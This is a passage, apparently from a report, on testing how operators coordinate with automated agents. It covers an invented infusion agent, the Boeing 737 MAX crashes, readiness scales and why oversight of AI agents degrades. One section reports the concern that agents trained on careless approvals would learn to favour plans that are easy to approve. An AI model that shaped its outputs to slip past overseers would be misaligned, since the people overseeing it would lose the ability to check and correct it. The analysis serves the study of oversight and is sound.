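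The algorithm did poorly on some cases that nurses found easy by themselves, and the nurses followed its mistaken predictions instead of overruling them. Adding the notes to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the marked data contradicted it. Rayo said in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

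Averaging performance across all cases would hide most of the harm the AI does when it misleads. Suppose the AI improves performance by 60% when it is right and worsens it by 110% when it misleads. If it is right in nine cases out of ten, the average effect is 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 110 = 43% better. The average stays positive as long as the AI is right in more than about 65% of cases. A hospital that saw only the 43% would not know that its nurses were failing to recognise emergencies when the AI misled them.

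The experiment had 462 participants, far more than most in this field, but it was simpler than work on a hospital ward. Most participants were undergraduates. They could not look at the patient, ask a colleague or check again in ten minutes, any of which might have exposed a bad prediction. The algorithm only gave advice, so it was a tool rather than a partially autonomous machine agent. When an agent acts on its own mistake, the operator may have less time to catch the mistake and then has to undo its effects.

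### Choosing cases and operators for a joint test

A team testing the infusion agent could begin by running it alone on many recorded or simulated operations. This is cheap and shows where the agent does well, struggles and fails. The team then picks cases of each sort for the doctors, and includes the busiest minutes from its forecast timeline. For example:

- a quiet period in which the agent works well
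- a clamp that comes off ten minutes later than planned
- slow bleeding, which the agent hides by steadily raising the dose
- a real fall in pressure while a nurse is drawing blood, which the agent ignores as a false reading
- a blocked tube just as the surgeon releases the clamp

Morey, Rayo and Woods recommend analysing cases where the AI excels, struggles and fails separately. Their method, Joint Activity Testing, also raises the difficulty in steps to find where performance collapses. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, explain that the aim is to anticipate how people and machine will cope with situations that nobody tested. These invented results show why the steps matter:

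| Complications in the case | Minutes outside the safe pressure range, by hand | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| One | 3 | 1 |
| Two | 5 | 3 |
| Three | 7 | 12 |

Both columns average 4.25 minutes. The agent helps in the easier cases, but performance with it worsens much faster after two complications. A team could reasonably expect even worse performance with four complications, but it would have to test that case to learn how much worse.

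The doctors tested should do this job, and they need enough practice with the agent that the test doesn't mainly measure unfamiliarity. Students may be good enough for an early trial of a screen. The pilot simulator studies are a better model for deciding whether to put the agent into use, since they used people who flew or were learning to fly the aircraft. Morey, Rayo and Woods report that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from AI's mistakes. A team therefore shouldn't test only its most senior doctors, or only the enthusiasts who volunteer first.

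Each doctor should also do comparable cases the old way, half of them starting by hand and half with the agent, so that practice doesn't favour either. The old way has to match how the doctors actually work now. In the drone experiments, the researchers moved all communication from voice to typed messages, partly because the agent handled text better. In an earlier comparison of ten voice crews and ten text crews, recipients took an average of 10.5 seconds to open typed messages. Voice crews scored somewhat higher, though the difference could be due to chance. Comparing the agent's crews with human crews that also type is a fair way to study the agent, but a buyer whose crews now talk to each other needs to know whether they would lose anything by switching.

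A team can start testing before the agent exists by having a person secretly play its part. Brown, Folger and colleagues (2021), in *Task Handoff Between Humans and Automation*, did this with 20 military officers in a firefighting game. As the pretend automation became more capable, the officers handed it more tasks by bundling several into one message, but they sent about as many messages and reported the same mental workload. A finding like this could correct a forecast of the operator's workload before anyone writes the software. The person playing the machine has to follow a strict script, or they will fill gaps with common sense that the real agent may not have.

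### What to measure, and what counts as a pass

Five kinds of measurement cover the main ways coordination can fail. The pass marks below are invented, except for the 50-second limit, which comes from the earlier calculation of how long the patient can wait.

| Measure | How to take it for the infusion agent | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Minutes with the pressure outside the safe range | No worse than by hand in any group of cases |
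| Time to notice | Time from the start of a fault to the doctor's first remark or action about it | 50 seconds or less for every doctor |
| Recovery | Time from noticing until the pressure has been back in range for two minutes | At most one minute longer than by hand |
| Conflicting actions | Doses by hand that duplicate or oppose a correction already under way | None that pushes the pressure above 100 |
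| Communication | Repeated questions, and important facts that nobody passed on | No more than by hand |

Counting events is usually better than asking an observer to rate "teamwork" from 1 to 5. In the drone experiment, two observers rated the quality of coordination at each target and agreed only moderately (0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). When they tagged specific behaviours, such as a repeated request, their agreement rose to 0.77.

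It also helps to take the measurements before, during and after each disturbance, because a doctor may handle the blocked tube well but miss something else five minutes later while still catching up. The National Academies committee considers these methods promising but wants more research to validate them.

The team should write down the pass marks before the first doctor arrives, because almost any set of results will include some that look good. In the drone experiment, the agent's crews matched human crews on the mission score, but the agent's own flying and the efficiency at each target were worse. A supporter of the agent could cite the first result and a critic the other two. They would have much less to argue about if the buyer had already decided which measures the agent had to pass.

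"No significant difference" shouldn't count as a pass either, because a small test often fails to detect a real difference. To show that the agent is no worse, a team has to say in advance how much worse would matter and test enough people to rule that out. Even if all 20 doctors notice the bleeding in time, the true share who would miss it could be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. To rule out a miss rate above 5%, 59 doctors in a row would have to notice it in time.

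Few hospitals can spare 59 anaesthesiologists, and Morey, Rayo and Woods acknowledge that their method is slow and expensive compared with automatic tests. A smaller test is still likely to find common problems. If a third of doctors would miss the bleeding, the chance that the first ten all notice it is under 2%. Testing ten people can therefore be enough to reject a bad design, but it is too few to certify that a design is good.

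### Agents that improved the team's results

Several experiments have had more encouraging results than the drone crews did. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) reports data from 119 people working with an agent that adapts to its partner's way of playing. Teams with the adaptive agent scored significantly higher than teams with either of two other agents, and people rated it as more fluent to work with than one of those two. Every team included an AI agent, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have done better without one.

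An agent can also help by anticipating what people need. Begerowski, Waldherr and colleagues (2022), in *Examining the Effects of Cognitive Assistive Agents on Team Coordination*, had pairs of people build toy carts from kits of parts. In one version, the "agent" tracked their progress and sent the next kit as they finished the previous one, without waiting for a request. A hidden experimenter made the agent's decisions. These teams were faster and made fewer errors, but the early results cover only seven teams and are at most suggestive.

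An agent's behavior also affects how much people do for it. In a hospital scheduling simulation, Chiou (2016), in *Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience*, had people share staff with a software agent that ran another hospital. The work alternated between slow and fast periods. When the agent was less willing to share, people gave it fewer staff or gave them later. When staff were shared by request, the two hospitals also treated fewer patients in total with the less willing agent.

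In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) ran 1,482 sessions of data-analysis work with simulated people in the human roles. Adding collaborators could lower performance when nothing organised how they worked together. Performance improved, most clearly in three-person teams, when the group had a shared memory and certain actions needed approval from a particular member. The two measures were tested together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Simulated people also don't get tired of approving things, so the results may not apply to an operator who already has too many requests.

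In the successful teams, the agent adapted to its partner or supplied things before anyone asked, or the team had clear rules about who approved what. The software pilot did too little of this, and its crews also had to fit their messages to a template. But the tasks also differed, and a team can score well without coordinating well. In the emergency-response experiment by McNeese and colleagues, teams made up only of AI agents did best, so the mixed teams may have beaten the human ones simply because the agents were better at the task.

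None of these experiments compared professionals doing their real job with and without an agent that acts on its own. They are a good source of features to try, but a hospital would still have to test those features on its own doctors.

### Retesting after an update

A test result applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2019) explains why a more accurate version can make the team perform worse. People learn where they can rely on a system and where they have to check it. An update may remove many errors but add a few in places where people have stopped checking.

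Suppose the old infusion agent makes ten mistakes in 100 difficult moments, all while somebody is drawing blood. The doctors know this, watch closely at those times, and catch nine of the ten. The new version makes five mistakes. One happens while somebody is drawing blood, and the doctors catch it. The other four happen in situations that the old version always handled correctly, and nobody catches them. The agent now makes half as many mistakes, but the number that reach the patient has risen from one to four.

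Bansal and colleagues proposed measuring an update's compatibility, which is the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right. Here the old version was right 90 times and the new one is right in 86 of those cases, so compatibility is 86 ÷ 90, or about 96%. On three high-stakes prediction tasks, they found that ordinary retraining didn't produce compatible updates. They suggested training the new version with a heavier penalty for errors the old version didn't make, which may make the system slightly less accurate.

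Their work concerned AI systems that give advice, but the argument should apply at least as strongly to an agent that acts, because operators also learn its timing, its messages and the order of its actions. An update can change all of these without introducing errors. If the new infusion agent raises the flow 20 seconds later than the old one, a doctor used to the old timing may decide that it has failed and give a dose by hand.

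Morey, Rayo and Woods warn that a patch can introduce new weaknesses while fixing the ones that testing revealed. They argue that a test should also help people recognise and recover from failures that nobody predicted, since no series of patches will remove them all. They base this advice on experience with their own tests and do not measure how often updates harm a team, which probably varies a great deal between systems.

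Repeating the whole joint test after every update would be impractical for software that changes every few weeks. The team can first run the old and new versions without operators on the same stored cases and list every difference in what they do, when they do it and what they display. If there is no difference an operator could notice, this comparison may be enough. Otherwise, the team has operators work through the cases that changed and a few of the original failures. Some of these operators should be experienced users of the old version, because their habits could cause errors that newcomers wouldn't make. A buyer can do this only if the supplier gives notice of updates and lets the buyer keep the old version until the test is finished.

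### What simulations and short experiments miss

Many experiments last less than an hour. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people recruited online played a cooperative cooking game with six AI partners in turn, and the median session took 34 minutes. That is long enough to learn whether an agent keeps getting in people's way, but not how people will work with it after a year. The drone crews had about seven hours, including training.

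Over months, operators develop workarounds, stop checking whatever has never failed, and may lose skills they no longer practise. Some of these changes improve coordination. An anaesthesiologist, for example, may learn to recognise the rising dose as a sign of bleeding far faster than a newcomer would. A short test can therefore underrate an agent. It can also overrate one, because participants are fresh, have one job, and know somebody is watching.

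Rare faults are particularly hard to test realistically. Suppose the agent misjudges a slow bleed once in 200 operations. A doctor who does four operations a week with it will encounter the fault about once a year. In a day of testing, they might encounter it twice, and by the second time they will be looking for it. Mixing in many ordinary cases helps, but a simulator session can't reproduce fifty weeks without the fault.

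Mistakes in a simulated operation, crash or break-in also have no real consequences, and a simulator includes only the complications its programmers thought of. A real operating room has a surgeon who changes the plan, a colleague who needs help next door, and perhaps a manager who wants the next operation to start on time.

A hospital can cover some of this by introducing the agent in stages, beginning with routine operations and a second anaesthesiologist in the room. It can then check the agent's records for doses that worked against each other and handovers that went badly. Six months later, it could add the slow-bleeding case to a routine training session without announcing it. If doctors who noticed the bleeding within 50 seconds in the original test now take two minutes, the agent has become less safe to work with, even though its software hasn't changed.

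## Why development projects underinvest in coordination

A joint test of the infusion agent needs a simulator, trained doctors and time to fix any problems it reveals, all of which compete for money with the agent itself. Companies underinvest in coordination because of how they organise, test and fund their projects, and rarely because developers decide it doesn't matter.

### The machine comes first

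Woods and Sarter describe development projects as organized around building the technology. The team starts with something the machine will do and a belief about how this will help people. Later, someone builds an interface to connect the machine to its users, and specialists may test whether people can use it. By then it is expensive to change the machine's modes or the information its software records, so the specialists can reword a label but can't easily change when the machine acts by itself.

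The developers may sincerely think this work is human-centred, since they care about users and tested the interface. As Woods and Sarter put it, "the road to technology-centered systems is paved with user-centered intentions". Some designers told Woods and Sarter they had wanted to go further but had to match an earlier cockpit, use a supplier's standard design or meet a deadline. Woods and Sarter accept that these pressures are real.

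Complexity also builds up without anyone choosing it. When two airlines ask for different features, the aircraft ends up with both. Each addition is reasonable, but every pilot then has to manage all of them.

This account rests on conversations and incidents in one industry in the 1990s, and Woods and Sarter didn't examine project budgets. It explains how a well-meaning team can neglect coordination but can't show how many teams do. Woods and colleagues complained in 1994 that 15 years of research on human error had "remarkably little impact" on developers and regulators, though that too was their impression.

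### Why the problem stays out of sight

Developers mostly test the machine by itself, which gives managers clear numbers. For example, an engineer can show that a new pump halves the error in drug flow. A colleague who wants money for smoother handovers between the machine and its operator has no such number unless someone has tested the two together, and it is hard to get money for that test without evidence of a problem.

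Operators' workarounds hide the evidence further. Woods and Sarter found that organisations create workarounds as well as individuals. Airlines issued cautionary notes, told pilots not to use certain features, or, as one training manager put it, "handled that problem with a policy". The airline's manual then tells pilots how to work around the defect, and the manufacturer sees an aircraft that rarely crashes.

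Accidents usually happen when several things go wrong together, such as a tired crew, an unusual route and a late transfer of control. Each accident therefore looks unique, and human error seems to be the only thing they share. Woods and Sarter cite analyses in which human performance contributed to 70 or 75% of aviation accidents. They read this as a reason to study how design affects people, but others take it to mean that people are the problem. The usual response is then more training, more procedures or more automation, and the added automation can create new coordination demands.

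In interviews, designers blamed operators' "erratic" behaviour and even "brain burps". Operators sometimes blame themselves. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, describes an experiment with simulated drone crews in which one member posed as an AI and deliberately made mistakes, such as misunderstanding messages. Some newcomers working with it concluded that they must be at fault because the AI ought to know the task better, so an incident report from such a crew would record the wrong cause.

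### Who pays for poor coordination

The company that could fix a coordination problem often gains little from doing so. Suppose the maker of the infusion agent could spend $400,000 on a clearer screen that cuts each doctor's training by two hours. The maker sells to 200 hospitals with 20 doctors each, and an hour of a doctor's time costs $150. The hospitals would save 200 × 20 × 2 × $150 = $1.2 million, three times the cost. But the maker gets none of these savings unless it can charge more for the agent.

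In these invented figures, each hospital saves $6,000, and the maker needs only $2,000 from each to break even. The market could solve the problem if hospitals could see the benefit before buying. But a data sheet normally gives flow accuracy, and buyers learn how long training takes only after the purchase.

In aviation, Woods and Sarter describe how each party looks to the others for a solution. Trainers want designers to simplify the aircraft, while designers want airlines to train pilots better and air traffic control to accommodate the automation. All of these changes might help, but the benefit is spread across the whole system, so each party can argue that someone else should pay. Changing a design that regulators have already approved also exposes a manufacturer to legal and commercial risk, which gives it a reason to argue that the existing design is safe enough.

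### The training squeeze

Training departments have to make up for much of the underinvestment in coordination. Pilots have more to learn on a more automated aircraft, including how the modes affect each other and how to manage them in unusual situations. Yet airlines expect automation to reduce the need for training, and they compete to keep courses short. One training manager told Woods and Sarter, "They're building a system that takes more time than we have for training people."

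Instructors coped in two main ways. One was to teach a basic set of modes and let pilots learn the rest "on the line", meaning on ordinary passenger flights. The other was to teach recipes, which are fixed sequences of steps for standard situations. Recipes save time and keep students from being overwhelmed, but they help little in situations they don't cover.

Both methods leave the hardest material until last. A pilot learns the easy modes from an instructor, then has to work out the difficult ones alone, possibly while flying near a busy airport. Woods and Sarter think starting with the basics can work if the basics form a sound foundation for the rest and the airline supports and checks later learning. An airline under pressure to shorten the course may well cut that later support too.

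Rarely used knowledge is the easiest to leave out because pilots can fly for months without it, but they need it when something unusual happens.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. The official inquiries allow these causes of underinvestment in coordination to be checked against a single development project.

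The MAX's engines, which were larger than those on earlier 737s, tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) was high. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and a sensor showed too high an angle. Pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS moved the stabiliser again if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later.

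The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS acted on only one. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the crew countered each push, though the last few only partly. On the Ethiopian flight, the difference was 59 degrees. That crew did use the switches that cut power to the stabiliser, but the aircraft was already so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling back on the controls. About half a minute before impact, the power appears to have been on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

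Most 737 MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS before the first crash. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing's programme leaders approved a more powerful version of MCAS in March 2016. Within hours, Boeing asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the more powerful version. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

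Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and correct it immediately. FAA guidance allows four seconds. In a simulator in November 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". One pilot's result can't show how long pilots usually take, but it was a good reason to test more of them. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that it told the FAA or the airlines, which the rules did not require it to do.

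The NTSB also found that, in the simulator tests used to rate the hazard, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have but left out the other effects of a faulty sensor. On the real flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. The crews had to work out which problem to deal with first. Boeing had rated the hazard "major", the second lowest of four levels, without testing pilots in that situation.

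Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX without simulator sessions, and its chief project engineer told the committee's staff that this was a "design objective". In a 2011 contract, Boeing agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of each MAX sold to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million.

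In 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have "a greater certification and training impact". Managers also rejected a backup airspeed indicator that year, partly because it might have led to simulator training. Boeing had allowed for up to 16 hours of training, but the FAA eventually approved a computer course that it estimated would take about two.

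### How well the MAX fits these causes

The clearest match is with operators whose skill hides a defect. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told them to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings he had seen, but not that the crew had needed to cut the stabiliser's power. The next crew therefore took off without information that might have saved them.

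The MAX fits the claim about late interfaces less well, because Boeing was already considering an MCAS warning light in 2012. Boeing never installed the light, which would have come on only when MCAS failed to act. In the accidents, MCAS acted when it shouldn't have. Endsley said, in testimony quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, that pilots needed a display showing each time MCAS engaged and what it did to the aircraft.

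The Southwest contract complicates the argument about who pays. Boeing would have borne some of the cost of extra training, which should have encouraged it to make an aircraft that was easy to learn. But the contract also gave Boeing a reason to insist that pilots needed no extra training, which it did. Its chief technical pilot talked at least one airline out of simulator sessions and boasted to a colleague about how much money this saved.

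After the accidents, some people questioned the pilots' ability, although both Lion Air pilots had more than 4,000 hours on 737s. The FAA did not treat the first crash simply as human error, and in December 2018 it estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if MCAS was not fixed. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months later.

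Coordination was only one of the things that failed:

| Kind of failure | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Sensor and control design | A sensor gave a false angle, MCAS relied on that sensor alone, and it could move the stabiliser far enough to endanger the aircraft |
| Coordination | Pilots didn't know about MCAS, no display showed it acting, it resumed after they corrected it, and other alerts drew their attention elsewhere |
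| Certification | FAA officials didn't know about the more powerful version, and Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf did not pass on the ten-second result |

Other inquiries support this division. FAA (2022) lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the power of MCAS over the stabiliser as separate safety issues. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, examined the certification in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to Shepardson and Freed's *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (2019), the panel found that the documents submitted to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as a complete function. The panel also described "undue pressures" on Boeing staff who did certification work, according to AIN (2019). PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reports that the panel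 wanted more attention to how pilots will handle growing automation.

MCAS probably would not have acted on either flight if it had compared its two sensors and stayed off when they disagreed, even if the pilots still knew nothing about it. So the MAX crashes do not show that spending on coordination was the cheapest way to prevent them. But an earlier crew survived the same fault, so better information could plausibly have saved the Lion Air flight too. Cooke also attributes the outcome to both a failed sensor and Boeing's failure to draw attention to the new automation.

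The Democratic majority's staff wrote the House report, which is harshly critical of Boeing. However, the main facts used here come from flight recorders, Boeing's own documents and interviews with its managers.

### What the spending figures show

The figures on spending are weak. Neither Woods and Sarter nor the NTSB's report on the MAX gives the share of a project's budget that goes to human-factors work. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that in 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours of repeat testing of the MAX's electronics to save money. Boeing also considered cutting 3,000 hours of flight-test support and 8,000 hours of work on an engineering simulator. These figures show where managers looked for savings, but they don't include the total hours planned, and much of the work may have had nothing to do with coordination.

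The cost of correcting a design late is just as hard to estimate. Boeing could have changed the MAX's design on paper in 2012, but when the committee reported in September 2020, the aircraft had been grounded for 18 months. Part of that delay came from other safety problems that emerged during the grounding, and a disaster on this scale is weak evidence of what a typical late correction costs.

Managers have no dependable benchmark for how much coordination work is enough. *Behind Human Error* opens with a parable in which managers ask whether the proposed fixes will be "worth the fortunes required" and the experts hesitate to answer. Thirty years later, there is still much better evidence for why projects underinvest in coordination than for how much they underinvest.

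### Do the builders of AI agents neglect the people who oversee them?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the same complaint about AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that vendors and regulators rely on human oversight but developers give overseers too little help. An overseer here is an operator who checks and approves what an agent does while also using it for their own work.

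Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them. It keeps asking for approval, and people eventually approve without paying attention, which is known as approval fatigue. As they do less of the work themselves, they lose the skills they need to judge it. Developers may then treat those careless approvals as signs of success and train the next agent on them, which would favour plans that are easy to approve.

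They also write that the mechanisms people need for effective oversight are "virtually absent" from current systems. The features of actual products suggest a more mixed picture:

| What the overseer needs | What agent products offer | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| To know what the agent will do | Many coding agents show a plan first | Experienced developers tend to assume that the agent will follow the plan |
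| To stop a harmful action | Agents ask for approval as they work | Frequent requests lead to approval fatigue |
| To check the work | Logs, screenshots and written reasoning | In the browser-agent studies, people missed many errors despite these |
| To stay alert and keep their skills | Guidance from Salesforce and Amazon's AWS describes human roles | It doesn't address how people behave during long sessions |

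"Virtually absent" is therefore too strong. Products give people plenty to look at and approve, but much less that helps them stay able to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues argue more convincingly that current designs centre on the agent, which decides what to show and when to ask.

Vendors have noticed at least part of the problem. Anthropic has written about approval fatigue, and its coding agent has a mode that skips some permission requests. Skipping requests reduces interruptions, but it improves oversight only if the remaining requests are the ones that need a person's judgement.

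The evidence for lasting harm to overseers is thin. Some of it comes from people's own accounts of losing concentration. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that task is very different from supervising an agent. They present the training loop as a possibility but don't demonstrate it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that research on how people oversee AI in real workplaces has only begun, so vendors have little evidence to draw on either.

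Vendors also have a commercial reason to neglect coordination. Mitchell and colleagues mention early evidence that users dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on AI. A vendor that makes people pause and think may lose customers to a competitor that lets them click straight through, even if the first vendor's agent is safer to work with.

### When low spending makes sense

Spending little on coordination is sometimes the right decision. If a machine will soon work without an operator, money spent on the operator's display will be wasted. Suppose better coordination costs $600,000 and saves $200,000 a year. It would take three years to pay for itself, so it isn't worth the cost if the machine will run unattended in two years.

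The weak point is the forecast that agents will need supervision only briefly. The first 737 was certified in 1967, and half a century later the 737 MAX still depended on its pilots to step in when its automation failed. AI agents are improving far faster than airliners did, so a developer might reasonably plan for a short period of supervision if the task is narrow and mistakes do little harm. But that is a poor plan where the law or the customer will require a person to remain responsible, however capable the machine becomes. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that failures are inevitable in systems that serve people with conflicting needs, so better-trained agents will not remove the need for oversight.

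Oversight can also take more time than it is worth. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that it can undermine the main attraction of an agent, its ability to work by itself. An office that checks every line of a routine summary may save no time by having an agent write it. But this is an argument against demanding more of the operator's time, which good displays and handovers are meant to reduce.

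Another argument is that people may learn when to trust agents without special training, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine waits while the user judges the results, but an agent may ask for approval in the middle of a long series of actions. People adapt best when mistakes are frequent enough to learn from and mild enough to survive. An office worker who corrects an agent's spreadsheet every day will learn what errors it tends to make, but a pilot who meets a fault once in a career can't learn that way. The crew that did cope with MCAS did not pass on what it had learned.

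The most serious objection is that the same money may prevent more harm if it goes into making the machine reliable. The sensors on the MAX support this. For the infusion agent, imagine that one budget could pay for either a more reliable agent or a better display:

| Option | Serious mistakes per 10,000 operations | Share the doctor misses | Mistakes that reach the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50 | 20% | 10 |
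| Better display | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| More reliable agent | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| More reliable agent, less watchful doctors | 20 | 40% | 8 |

Improving reliability is the better investment if the doctors stay as alert as before. But people are poor at watching for rare events, so the doctors may miss a larger share of the mistakes that remain. In this invented example, the display becomes the better investment once they miss more than 25% of those mistakes. A development team can't learn how many the doctors will miss from tests of the agent alone.

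The table also includes only the agent's mistakes. In the block-carrying game, the agent made none and still got in people's way. An infusion agent that never errs can still raise the dose just as the doctor injects the drug by hand, and spending more on the agent's reliability will not prevent that.

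## Writing coordination into budgets, contracts and certification

Coordination work rarely improves a figure on the infusion agent's data sheet, so it is easy to cut when a project runs late. A company can protect this work by deciding before design starts who is responsible for it, what its budget is, what the agent must achieve and what happens if the agent fails.

### Safeguards inside the project

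The owner should be one named person who can refuse a release and doesn't report to the manager responsible for the delivery date. If a committee owns the work, each member can assume somebody else has checked the handovers. The owner needn't be a human-factors specialist but must be able to hire one.

The budget line should cover the whole job, including repairs. Out of a $6 million project, a company might set aside $600,000:

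- $80,000 to study operations and forecast the doctor's new tasks
- $150,000 for prototype displays and controls
- $240,000 for two joint tests with doctors
- $130,000 to change the design afterwards

These figures are invented. The last item is the most important to protect, because a team that can pay for a test but not for the changes needed afterward can only record the problems. Moving money out of this line should require the owner's signature.

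Coordination requirements also need the same status as machine performance requirements. They should be in the same specification as flow accuracy, coordination failures should go on the same defect list, and the same senior person should decide on exceptions. If a 5% error in drug flow blocks a release, a failed handover should block it too.

Three review points are probably enough for a project of this size. At the first, the owner checks the forecast timeline and the interdependence table before the team decides which tasks the agent will do. The second requires a prototype trial with perhaps ten doctors before the team settles the agent's modes and what its software records. The third is the full joint test before release. The project stops at any review point where the required evidence is missing. Managers will sometimes have good reasons to go ahead anyway, so a waiver should state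 which requirement the agent failed, who accepts the risk and when the company will fix the problem.

A buyer can write many of the coordination requirements into a contract. A hospital might hold back 15% of the price until the agent passes agreed tests with the hospital's own doctors. The maker then has a financial reason to build a clearer screen. The contract should also give the hospital notice of updates and access to the agent's records.

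The evidence for these safeguards comes from past projects that went wrong, not from comparisons of projects with and without them. The safeguards also can't help much if the requirements are so loose that any design would meet them.

### Three sample requirements

Each vague version below sounds reasonable in a specification, and a poor design could meet it.

| Vague version | Poor design that passes | Measurable version |
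|---|---|---|
| The agent shall keep the user informed of its status | A small label changes on the second page of a menu | The agent silently stops relying on the pressure sensor while doctors are busy. All 20 doctors tested can say what changed and why within 50 seconds |
| The user shall be able to override the agent at any time | The only override is an off switch | As the clamp comes off, all 20 doctors can cap the drug flow within 5 seconds at the first attempt, and the agent keeps controlling the drug below the cap |
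| The agent shall give adequate warning before it reaches its limits | An alarm sounds at the limit, or sounds so often that doctors silence it | The agent warns at least 6 minutes before reaching its maximum flow in at least 57 of 60 simulated slow bleeds, and gives at most 2 such warnings in 40 operations without a fault |

The 50-second and 6-minute limits were worked out earlier, and the other numbers are illustrative. A buyer who needs more certainty than a test with 20 doctors can provide has to pay for a larger one.

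The third requirement has to cover both missed bleeds and false alarms, because an agent could avoid every missed bleed by warning constantly, or every false alarm by never warning. It is also easy to check, since the team can run all 100 cases without a doctor present.

When requirements are measurable, developers can design for the test. If they know the sensor fault is coming, they can make the message for that fault very large and neglect the rest. The owner should therefore keep a longer list of faults and choose from it on the day of the test.

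### Human readiness levels

Managers who oversee several projects rarely read individual requirements. Many instead track technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that originated at NASA in the 1970s and runs from basic research to a finished system in service. *A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale (ANSI/HFES 400-2021)* points out that this scale does not measure whether a technology is ready for people to use.

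The consequences can be expensive. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2022) describes a US Army technology that was not ready for its users. The Army found incomplete task analyses and key functions that were hard to use, and nobody had considered what the users could manage physically and mentally. The laboratory's Heather James helped develop the human readiness scale, which the American National Standards Institute approved in September 2021. Its nine levels run beside the older ones. In simplified form:

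| Level | Technology readiness | Human readiness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have observed the basic principles | Researchers have observed the relevant human abilities and limits |
| 2 | Someone has proposed a use | The team has defined concepts and guidelines centred on the user |
| 3 | Experiments show that the key function is possible | The team has set requirements for human performance and interaction |
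| 4 | Components work together in the laboratory | The team has modelled the design and tested parts of the job |
| 5 | Components work in realistic conditions | Users have tried prototypes in simulations of parts of the job |
| 6 | A prototype works in realistic conditions | The mature design works with users in a high-fidelity simulator or the real setting |
| 7 | A prototype works in the real setting | Representative users have tested the real hardware and software in the real setting |
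| 8 | The finished system passes its tests | Users and the finished system pass their tests together |
| 9 | The system works in regular service | People use it successfully in the full range of conditions, and somebody monitors how they do |

Suppose the infusion agent is at technology level 7 and human level 4. A prototype has controlled blood pressure in a real operating room, but doctors have tried only parts of the job. The design is becoming expensive to change before anyone knows whether doctors can work with it, so it makes sense for a manager to fund the simulator trials at human levels 5 and 6 before more features.

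A gap in the other direction, with the human level ahead, is less worrying. It may arise when doctors have worked well with a simulation of an agent that hasn't been built yet. But those results hold only if the finished agent behaves like the simulated one.

The size of the gap is a rough guide at best, because the steps on the scale don't involve equal amounts of work or risk. The scale also loses a lot of detail. According to *Human Readiness Levels and Human Views as Tools for User-Centered Design* (2024), a standard set of questions produces a single number for the system. An agent with an excellent screen but an untested handover could still score fairly well, so a manager should ask for a level for each main function and look at the lowest.

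The standard has a more serious limitation. It defines the levels but gives no process for producing the data behind them, as Handley (2025) observes in *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)*. The standard relies instead on the organisation's existing policies. A company with weak policies could therefore give itself a high score in good faith, so a buyer should ask to see the tests behind the score.

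The US Department of Defense has adopted the Human Readiness Level scale, its first measure of this kind, according to DSIAC's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025). Military buyers now have a common term to put in contracts, but the adoption is too recent to show whether their equipment has become easier to work with.

### What regulators require

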